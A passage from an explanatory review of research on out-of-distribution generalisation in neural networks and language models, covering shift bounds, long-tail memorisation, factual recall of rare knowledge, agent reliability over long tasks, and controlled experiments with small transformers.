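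Straight-line extrapolation helps when the true function is linear, but only with suitable data. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, provided the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed it only one sign, the errors outside the training data were much larger. Marcus's network for even numbers had the same problem because the last binary digit never varied. Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations cause similar errors. For example, if every camel in a set of training photographs stands in a desert, the direction "camel without desert" is missing.

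The theorem does not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, which multiply features together and rescale them at every layer. It also does not establish how a network behaves on inputs that fall outside the training range but would fall inside it if they were described differently.

### When only the frequencies change

The simplest positive result concerns cases that the training data did include. Suppose the correct answers stay the same and only the mix of cases changes. Write p(x) for the frequency of case x in training, q(x) for its frequency in use, and L(x) for the model's average loss on it. If no case is more than C times as frequent in use as in training, then q(x) ≤ C·p(x) for every x, and

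R_Q(f) = Σ q(x)L(x) ≤ C·Σ p(x)L(x) = C·R_P(f).

The only other requirement is that losses are never negative. The bound holds for any model, however large, and however its makers trained it.

For example, suppose an image classifier is wrong on 0.3% of cases from its training distribution, where 2% of scenes are at night. In use, 20% are at night, but night scenes and day scenes look the same as before. Then C is 10, and the error rate can rise to at most 3%. It reaches 3% if all the errors are at night, because the classifier then gets 15% of night scenes wrong, and 15% of 20% is 3%. If it is wrong equally often by day and night, the error rate stays at 0.3%. The bound gives only the maximum, so predicting the actual error rate requires separate error rates for day and night.

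Cases outside the support have no finite ratio, but one can count them all as errors. If a share u of the cases in use are of kinds that never occur in training, the error rate is at most u + C·R_P. If 1% of scenes are in snow, which the classifier has never seen, the bound rises from 3% to 4%. This bound quantifies the coverage version of the sceptical claim, with C measuring how thin the coverage is and u measuring how much is missing. Redko and colleagues describe related bounds that use an average of the ratio q/p instead of its maximum, so a few extreme cases matter less.

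But C becomes very large when inputs have many features. Suppose an image has 100 independent features, and the shift makes some value of each feature 10% more common. An image that combines all those values becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as common. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that in many high-dimensional problems the training distribution doesn't cover the new one at all.

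However, most of those features may be irrelevant to the answer. If a network turns each input into a representation that keeps only what matters, two distributions that look very different can become nearly the same. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out when this succeeds for a learner that has unlimited data from one domain, such as photographs, and must then work in another, such as sketches. The representation must preserve the information needed to predict the label and have the same support in every domain.

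They also proved that nobody can find such a representation reliably from the training domain alone. For every new domain outside the training domain's support where a chosen representation beats a constant one, which throws away all information, there are many where it does worse. This result counts possible domains much as the no-free-lunch theorems count labellings, so the same reservation applies. The knowledge missing from the training domain could come from broader data, such as the internet captions that Ruan and colleagues point to. A photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to have similar captions, so a network that learns to match images with captions will tend to represent the two images alike. They suggest that this helps explain the robustness of CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on 400 million captioned images. If so, broader training can bring unfamiliar cases inside the support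 of the representation, as well as adding familiar ones.

### Why a preference for simple rules helps

When new cases remain outside the support, success depends on which rule the network learns, out of the many that fit the data. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 fits the formula i(i + 2), counting from i = 0, which makes the next term 24. It also fits i(i + 2) + i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3), which makes the next term 48. The four terms don't determine which formula is right, but a learner biased towards shorter rules will predict 24.

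Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world data tend to follow short rules and that neural networks tend to learn such rules. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Almost all strings are close to incompressible, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. A uniform average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones. But when they used trained networks to compress real labels, the labels of image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried shrank to well below their original size.

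Their evidence about networks is more surprising. They took tables of data on airline delays and web page clicks, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated. They also generated number sequences from short formulas and found that GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences with longer formulas. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random parameters, produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

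This answers the no-free-lunch argument well, because it identifies a bias in networks that matches a feature of real data. It is weaker as an argument about unfamiliar inputs. Simplicity is relative to a language, so what is short for a network may not be short for a person. A straight line is simple for a ReLU network but a repeating wave is not, which is why the temperature forecast went wrong. Goldblum and colleagues themselves mention that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input. This prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

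### Building from familiar parts

Many tasks combine a few operations in many ways. With ten operations and chains of five, there are 100,000 possible chains, so a training set of 2,000 covers at most 2% of them but can include every operation hundreds of times. A learner that learns the ten operations and how to join them therefore has nearly all it needs, unlike one that treats each chain as a separate case. Small errors do add up, however. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is right about 90% of the time.

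Xu and colleagues show that a network can extrapolate better when its design includes the non-linear step of a task. They used graph networks, which pass information between connected points, to find shortest routes. One way to find the shortest route to a town is to add each neighbouring town's best known distance to the length of the connecting road, keep the smallest total, and repeat. If the design includes taking the minimum, the network has to learn only the addition, which is linear. Such networks worked on larger maps and on road lengths outside their training range. Networks with the more common design, which adds up the messages from neighbours, have to learn the minimum, which is not linear, and they extrapolated badly.

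A better description of the input can have the same effect. If the temperature network receives the day of the year instead of the running date, next October falls within the range of its training data. In both cases, someone knew enough about the problem to choose the right structure. The paper suggests that pretraining on broad data might find useful structure without such help, but its theorems don't establish this.

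### When the shorter rule is the wrong one

For one kind of problem, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact reason not to rely on a very general network to learn the structure from data. The paper compares two ways for a language model to work through a calculation. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes every intermediate step into one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a fresh text for each subproblem, reads only that subproblem while solving it, and passes back only the answer. To find the last digit of (2 × 2)² + 1, it would hand over "double 2", get back 4, hand over "square 4", get back 6 (the last digit of 16), and add 1 to get 7.

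They first proved that the chain-of-thought model can express the recursive rule. It needs a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters to work out which part of the text belongs to the current subproblem. On new cases from the training distribution, this extra generality costs little. If a rule takes k bits to describe and fits n independent examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate is at most

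(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A rule of 10,000 bits that fits a million examples is wrong on at most about 0.7% of new cases, with 99% confidence. Choosing from a set of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the rule's length.

The bound applies equally to every short rule that fits, including the wrong ones. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and sees every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings may well be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts. If so, a learner that prefers the shortest description will pick the list, even though it could express the right rule, and will fail on 000111.

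In chain-of-thought, the surrounding text offers many such shortcuts. For example, if an intermediate result happens to equal the final answer throughout training, copying it is easier than recomputing the answer. Suppose a rule that reads the whole text fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues proved that such a rule must be a shortcut, meaning that it gets some subproblem right within its training text but wrong when that subproblem stands alone. Otherwise, the same rule applied to the subproblems alone would also fit the data, contradicting the assumption that every such rule is longer. A model that sees only the current subproblem can't depend on the surrounding text, so if it is right on every subproblem in training, it will be right on those subproblems inside any larger problem. The theorem doesn't guarantee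 that it will be right on new subproblems.

They tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. The recursive and chain-of-thought models were both nearly perfect on calculations up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times that long, the recursive model was right 99.3% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 24.5%. Beyond five times the limit, the recursive model was right 76.4% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 9.7%, which is about what guessing among ten digits would give. The recursive model lost accuracy there because some of its subproblems were longer than any in training.

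In further tests, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data that no longer worked at test time. In one, an intermediate result always matched the final answer during training. Once the match no longer held, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and 92.7% of its answers were copies of the intermediate result. The recursive model, which could not see the intermediate result, scored 87.3%. The chain-of-thought model never scored above 15% after any of the six shortcuts stopped working.

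These are strong results for the mechanism, but the comparison favours recursion because the training texts already divided each calculation into self-contained subproblems. In ordinary work, someone has to find the right division, and hiding the rest of a contract while interpreting one clause could remove information needed to interpret it. More varied training can also remove shortcuts without isolating subproblems, because a shortcut that fails on some of the training examples no longer fits the data. A model that has read about a subject in thousands of settings has lost many of its shortcuts, though nobody can say how many remain.

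### What the theorems leave open

Applying these results to a real system requires numbers that the theorems do not supply. Estimating λ requires labelled cases from the new conditions. Calculating the ratio C requires knowledge of both distributions, which nobody has for web text and users' prompts. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and training by small adjustments to the parameters is not guaranteed to find the shortest rule that fits. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing the training data themselves, so that they know which combinations are missing, and then changing one thing at a time. For a model trained on data they cannot inspect, they can still put a familiar subproblem in a new context and see whether the answer changes.

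## How rare cases limit reliability

One of the bounds in the previous section depended on u, the share of cases in use whose kind never occurred in training. This share is rarely zero, even if the world never changes, because when many kinds of case are rare, any finite training set will miss some that eventually appear in use. How quickly more data shrinks this share depends on how common the various kinds are.

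### The share of cases that training missed

Suppose every case belongs to one of many kinds, and kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases. The chance that n independent examples include none of kind i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Multiplying this by pᵢ and adding up over all kinds gives the expected share of new cases whose kind was absent from the examples:

U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

With 1,000 equally common kinds, U is 37% after 1,000 examples, 0.7% after 5,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000. But in real data, some kinds are usually far rarer than others. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) found that more than half of the distinct words in the first 20,469 words of a book appeared only once.

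The Good–Turing estimate of U doesn't require knowing the frequencies. It is the share of examples that are the only one of their kind in the sample. The expected value of this share is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is U(n − 1). So if 20% of the examples are one of a kind, about 20% of new cases will be of a kind missing from the sample.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) link some of the plausible false statements that language models produce to facts that are rare in the training text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid these mistakes by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text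 badly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

### Why the last errors take the most data

Hutter worked out how fast U falls for a very simple learner, which stores every example, is right about any kind it has stored and is wrong about every other kind. Its expected error rate is U(n). He assumed that the frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the i-th most common kind has a share proportional to 1/i^(α+1) for some α > 0. The error rate then follows a power law too:

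U(n) ≈ c · n^(−α/(1+α)), where c depends only on α.

For α = 1, suppose kind i has a share of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the most common kind makes up half of all cases, the next a sixth and the next a twelfth. A sample of n examples will include most kinds with a share above 1/n, which are roughly the first √n kinds. The later kinds have a combined share of about 1/√n, or more precisely 0.886/√n. With 10,000 examples, the learner has seen roughly the first 100 kinds and gets 0.9% of new cases wrong. To cut its error rate to 0.09%, it must see roughly the first 1,000 kinds. The thousandth kind turns up only about once in a million cases, so the learner needs about a million examples. Cutting errors to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples.

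Rare kinds matter more when α is smaller. At α = 0.1, the same tenfold improvement would take a hundred billion times as much data.

Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", but he thought it captured a true reason why the errors of real networks fall as a power of the amount of data. The model's errors follow a power law too, but this is weak evidence for his view, because other mechanisms also produce power laws.

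### When rare cases share parts

The hundredfold increase depends on the learner memorising each kind separately, so that nothing it learns about one kind helps with another. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied artificial data in which the kinds share parts. Each input starts as a single symbol. A rule expands it into a group of lower-level symbols, and further rules expand those, much as a sentence divides into phrases and a phrase into words.

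Suppose each symbol expands into two, with three levels, 25 symbols per level and 25 possible rules per symbol. This gives 25⁸, or about 150 billion, different inputs, and a learner that stored each one separately would have to see most of them. But each rule appears in very many inputs, so about 25⁴ examples, or roughly 390,000, are enough to learn all the rules, according to a formula from the same group's earlier work that matched experiments with deep networks.

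In that calculation, all the rules are equally common. When Cagnetta and colleagues made the frequencies of some rules follow a power law and trained networks to classify whole inputs, the error eventually fell with the same exponent as for Hutter's memorising learner. One unfamiliar part of an input could be enough to make the answer wrong. When the task was instead to predict the next token, the overall exponent depended on the hierarchy, not on how common the rules were. Shared structure can greatly reduce how much there is to learn, but whether rare parts still slow learning depends on the task.

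### Why accurate models memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner needs to memorise to get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data, although people often treat memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. By his definition, a learner has memorised a training example's label if it gets the example right but would probably have got it wrong without that example in its training data.

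Suppose a set of 50,000 bird photographs includes just one of a bird seen from directly below. One example isn't enough to determine whether this view might make up one in 50,000 of all bird photographs or one in a billion. Memorising the label raises overall accuracy by around 1/50,000 in the first case, because it helps with later photographs of the same kind, but makes little difference in the second. Since a learner can't distinguish the two cases, it has to memorise both sorts of example to gain that accuracy.

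Each gain is tiny, but there are many of them in a long-tailed dataset. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the one-off examples does about seven percentage points worse. This assumes that the learner cannot infer the missing labels from the other examples. If it could, it would not need to memorise.

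Experiments support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found that image networks memorise some training examples that significantly improve their accuracy on similar-looking test images. Feldman also cites results from privacy-preserving training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model and so prevents this kind of memorisation. In one comparison, a network trained this way to read house numbers in photographs was 82.7% accurate, against 92.8% with ordinary training. But privacy-preserving training may reduce accuracy in other ways too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also says it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

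### Counting facts in the training text

Researchers with access to a model's training data can test the effect of rarity directly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched 2.1 terabytes of text for documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten matching documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

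The count of documents for each question is rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which is evidence that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents in the training text, deleted all those documents (about 30% of the text) and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the first model had got wrong. This is good evidence that the documents helped cause the correct answers.

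Accuracy on rare facts improved with model size, but slowly. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. These models were answering from memory. When the researchers put a paragraph containing the answer in the prompt, accuracy rose greatly and was no longer lower for rare facts.

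Later studies found similar patterns. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used small language models whose whole pretraining text is public, and searched that text for the answers to about 14,000 questions. Accuracy for the larger of these models was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. Giving the models a relevant passage reduced the difference but did not remove it.

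Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, extended the comparison to recent systems with 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall, but the best models scored only about 22–28% at the most obscure level, and some of their correct answers there were probably guesses. Li assigned most of the levels according to which reference models could answer a question, so some of the relation between size and score comes from the test's design.

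Li's comparison over time does not have this problem. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models held hardly any more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. But on standard tests that depend more on skill, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Li's explanation is that a model can store a general method compactly but has to store each arbitrary fact separately, such as the year a student contest began.

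### Counting concepts in the training images

Image models also depend on how often a concept appears in their training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined 34 models that either match images with text, as CLIP does, or generate images from text. "Zero-shot" means doing a task without any training examples made for that task. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of tests appeared in both an image and its caption across five pretraining datasets. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time its frequency was multiplied by a given factor, so steady gains took exponentially more examples.

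The researchers then removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million. Overall accuracy fell substantially, but its relation to frequency stayed the same, so near-copies of the test images do not explain that relation.

They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, though the gap was smaller for more capable models. Part of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than rarity, since most people would also struggle to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes. Still, the study is good evidence that "zero-shot" success often depends on how much related material was in the pretraining data, as the coverage version of the sceptical claim predicts.

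### What breadth adds

Giving a system more tasks adds more kinds of rare case. Under Hutter's assumptions with α = 1, a learner with a million examples of one task has an error rate of about 0.09%. Dividing the million examples equally among ten unrelated tasks raises its error rate on each to 0.28%. But if the ten tasks involve exactly the same kinds of case, every example helps with all of them and the error rate stays at 0.09%.

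Real tasks fall between these extremes. Learning when a Belgian bridge opened doesn't help a model work out when a Peruvian one did, but learning to read a table in an engineering report may well help it read tables in medical papers. Breadth can also help indirectly with arbitrary facts, because a model that has learned to read many kinds of document can look up a fact it never memorised.

New combinations of familiar things are an intermediate case. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP handled new combinations of objects better when each object had been common in its pretraining data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can also combine rare examples it has memorised to handle cases it has not seen.

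### Small errors in long tasks

How much rare failures matter also depends on how many chances there are to fail. If a task has T steps, each step succeeds with probability r, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability rᵀ. For 100 steps:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

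Going from the first row to the second requires cutting errors tenfold, for which Hutter's learner would need a hundred times as much data when α = 1. Checking the work can achieve the same cut with far fewer resources. If a program's tests catch nine errors in ten and the system then fixes them, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

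Evidence since then is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a mistake. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on short tasks and on tasks about four times as long. One model's success rate fell from 76% to 22%, below the 33% that a constant failure rate predicts. But the average over all ten fell only from 76% to about 51%, above the predicted figure of roughly 34%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now thinks that the failure rate falls as a task continues. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than he first predicted but worse on short ones, so anyone who needs high reliability would have to keep tasks even shorter.

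Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and fails on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average reliability on a first step is 99%, which would give a 37% success rate on 100-step tasks if all tasks were equally difficult, but it completes about 57% of them. The failure rate seems to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task.

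Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. On 83% of tasks, an agent's repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This suggests that many failures are tied to particular tasks rather than random. If so, retrying a failed task is less useful than the simple formula implies, because the second attempt will often fail too.

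### Average scores and demanding jobs

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance attributed the slower progress of self-driving cars, compared with language models, to the difference between average and worst-case performance. Benchmarks usually report average accuracy. On MNIST, a simple test of reading handwritten digits, the best models reach about 99.9%. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal failure in ten billion decisions.

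The digit figure counts every misread digit as an error, but Vance's figure counts only fatal driving mistakes, and most mistakes kill nobody because the driver corrects them or someone else brakes. Drivers are therefore much less reliable per decision than Vance's figure suggests, though driving still requires far more than 99.9% accuracy.

Ordinary benchmarks are too small to show whether a system meets such a demand. Being 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in N requires about 3N independent trials without a failure. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so even a perfect score could only show that the error rate is below about 0.03%. Showing that a system makes fewer than one fatal error in ten billion decisions would require about 30 billion decisions, or 300 million miles, without a fatal error.

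A system can also become safer by detecting cases it may get wrong and passing them to a person. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time and hands over 2% of its cases, including 90% of those it would have got wrong. Its error rate on the rest is then about 0.1%. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains.

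## Experiments in which the training data are known

Few people outside the companies that build the leading language models know what is in the training data. When such a model solves a problem, it is hard to tell whether its training data included a similar one. Researchers can instead train small models from scratch on generated data, leave out one kind of case, and then test the models on it.

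In *It Ain't That Bad* (2024), small transformers learned to add three-digit numbers from 10,000 sums, about 1% of all the possible ones. They were almost 100% accurate on other three-digit sums and 0% accurate on longer numbers. They added only the last three digits of each longer number, so their answer to 1349 + 2705 was 1054 instead of 4054. Each number in the training data had leading zeros to fill five places, so the first two places were always zero and the data contained no examples of what other digits there would mean. Marcus's network for even numbers failed for the same reason.

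### How many tasks a model needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a transformer must train on before it can learn new ones from its prompt (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs x and an output y, equal to the weighted sum w·x plus noise. The model had to predict the next output. The researchers trained it on millions of prompts, all from a fixed set of M tasks, then tested it on new tasks.

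One strategy is to assume that the M training tasks are the only possible ones. The model then averages them, giving task i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

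Suppose there is one input instead of eight, σ² is 0.25, and the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes of −1, 0.5 and 2. A prompt contains the points (1, 1.2) and (2, 2.4) from a new line with slope 1.2. Averaging the known slopes, weighted by how well they fit these points, gives 0.77, while ridge regression gives 1.14. With more examples, the weighted average approaches 0.5, the nearest known slope, while ridge regression approaches the correct slope of 1.2.

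With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's predictions matched those of the averaging strategy, and it did badly on new tasks. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, more training on the same tasks moved the model towards ridge regression, whereas somewhat below it, more training moved the model towards averaging and made it worse on new tasks.

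This result is evidence against the claim that a function fitted to examples can only reproduce them. Averaging the known tasks gives the lowest possible error on the training distribution, so a model that fitted perfectly would have memorised those tasks. The transformer fitted its training data slightly less well and learned a more general method.

The new tasks didn't have to be close to the training tasks either. Going from 8 inputs to 32 raised the threshold only about fourfold, although the number of tasks needed to fill the space densely grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But every task was linear, and the new tasks came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks.

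Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tried functions of a new type. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on prompts from two families of functions at a time. In one mixture, half the functions had 20 non-zero coefficients and half had two. Sixteen examples are too few to determine 20 coefficients but can be enough to find two. The model identified the family from the prompt and predicted about as well as a model trained on that family alone.

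Another mixture consisted of straight lines and sine waves. The model handled either, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from the sum of a line and a wave and both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves of very low or very high frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

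Raventós and colleagues' training tasks varied in every direction that the new ones did, but Yadlowsky and colleagues' training data never contained a sum of two families, so the model had no evidence that functions could be added. The failure is good evidence that transformers don't combine functions automatically, but weak evidence about a model whose training includes many sums of different kinds. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to train a version that handled the numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but could not get its loss to fall much.

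### The "mirage" of step-by-step reasoning

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, which might let them combine familiar operations in new ways. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using two operations on strings of letters. A letter shift moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write down the result of each.

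Zhao and colleagues' models got 100% of new strings entirely right when the combinations had appeared in training. In one experiment, the models trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, two rotations in a row, where they got 0.01% right. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

However, the training data contained a shortcut. Whenever the first operation was a rotation, the second was a letter shift, so a model could ignore the part of the prompt that named the second operation. The errors fit this explanation, since the models got the first step right every time and almost always got the final answer wrong. When the researchers instead left out two letter shifts in a row, the models tended to follow a letter shift with a rotation, as they had in training. The training data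 had many different strings but only three combinations of operations, far too few to show that the two choices are independent.

The same applies to length. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters, bringing the length back to four.

The models had failed on new combinations, but they quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data for further training. This supports the coverage version of the sceptical claim, although the models needed very little extra coverage.

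Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two pretrained language models (8 and 14 billion parameters) after further training on the same kind of data. They also proved a bound on the error under a new distribution, but it allows any error for combinations that never occurred in training, so it cannot explain these failures. Their experiments are good evidence that written steps do not by themselves produce a general rule, but not that models with broader training lack one.

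### More variety, more abstract rules

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the diversity of the training data directly. Their models received three tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and had to complete the pattern. For example, the answer is "moon" after "cat dog dog, sun moon" and "sun" after "cat dog cat, sun moon". The experiments used arbitrary tokens.

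Li and Webb tested whether a model's correct answers came from an abstract rule or from statistics about particular tokens. They averaged the model's internal activity at the third token, separately for ABA and ABB examples. Then, while the model was working on a prompt, they subtracted one average and added the other. If the model represents the rule separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other rule gives. They call the share of prompts where this happens the flip rate.

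The flip rate was near 0% for models trained on 200 different examples and 100% for those trained on 100,000. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, the flip rate when models first became accurate was 5% if they had trained on two rules and 95% if they had trained on ten. Some models with small vocabularies also developed the abstract mechanism if training continued long after they had become accurate.

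In one experiment, some tokens appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. As the share of such tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, but accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed near 100% and so did not reveal the difference. Li and Webb then swapped the roles at test time. When every token had appeared in only one role during training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

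The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention, the transformer component that relates tokens to one another, also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps to become accurate. Results were similar on a second task, which required the models to remember which attribute went with which name. These are small models on very simple tasks, and they reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier research had found in large language models. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that more varied data can change what a network learns, as well as how many cases it covers. It also suggests that the training data in the experiments with letter strings were not varied enough.

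### New maps and longer routes

A model can learn a general rule and still be unable to apply it over enough steps. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained eight-layer transformers to find shortest routes on grid maps with some roads blocked. The models first learned which points were neighbours from random walks on all the maps. They were then trained on shortest routes from only one map, which had 2,000 points. On the other maps, they found a shortest route more than 90% of the time, provided it was no longer than the routes in training. These maps were not completely new to the models, because the random walks had covered them, but the models had not been trained to find shortest routes on them.

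Routes longer than those in training were much harder. Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves, both short enough to be familiar, and tested the halves separately:

| Length of route | Both halves right | Whole route right when both halves are | Whole route right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 steps | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| 31–40 steps | 80% | 59% | 53% |

The decline occurred mainly because the models often failed on the whole route even when they could solve both halves. Mistakes within the halves explain only a small part of it. A program that found a suitable halfway point and gave the model each half separately would have raised accuracy on the longest routes from 53% to about 80%. The recursive models in Yang and colleagues' experiments had this advantage.

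The study also separated the effects of data, training method and extra computation. For a fixed number of training routes, including many different pairs of start and end points worked better than including many routes for each pair. In one comparison, success on new maps was 94% with one route per pair and 82% with 32. The share of the training map's points that the routes covered also limited success. Covering at least 64% of the points allowed about 90% success on new maps, but if the routes covered few points, pairing those points in more ways could not make up for the missing ones.

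Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct route, avoided the decline that came from too many passes over the same examples, but it never did better than the best model trained on examples alone. Generating ten answers and keeping the shortest raised success on long routes, though success still fell steeply as the routes got longer.

Adding a small number of 32- or 34-step routes, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even in much larger numbers, and adding 80-step routes made the results worse.

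Tong and colleagues tested their advice about data by training a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 1,000 worked solutions to physics problems. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 77% when the problems covered as many sets of mathematical operations as possible. Accuracy reached 74% with fewer sets of operations but more problems for each, and only 70% with ten solutions per problem. This makes it more likely that the finding about coverage applies beyond grid maps, although the differences are modest and come from a single model.

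The routes experiment required the models to answer without working anything out first. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) took models that accept images, trained them on small maps and tested them on larger ones. These models also struggled with longer solutions, but writing out the reasoning in a suitable format greatly improved their accuracy. The kind of reasoning in the training data also matters. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* found that models generalised better to new maps after training on longer solutions with backtracking than after training on the most efficient ones. Padding the solutions with arbitrary repetition did not help.

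### Measuring distance from the training data

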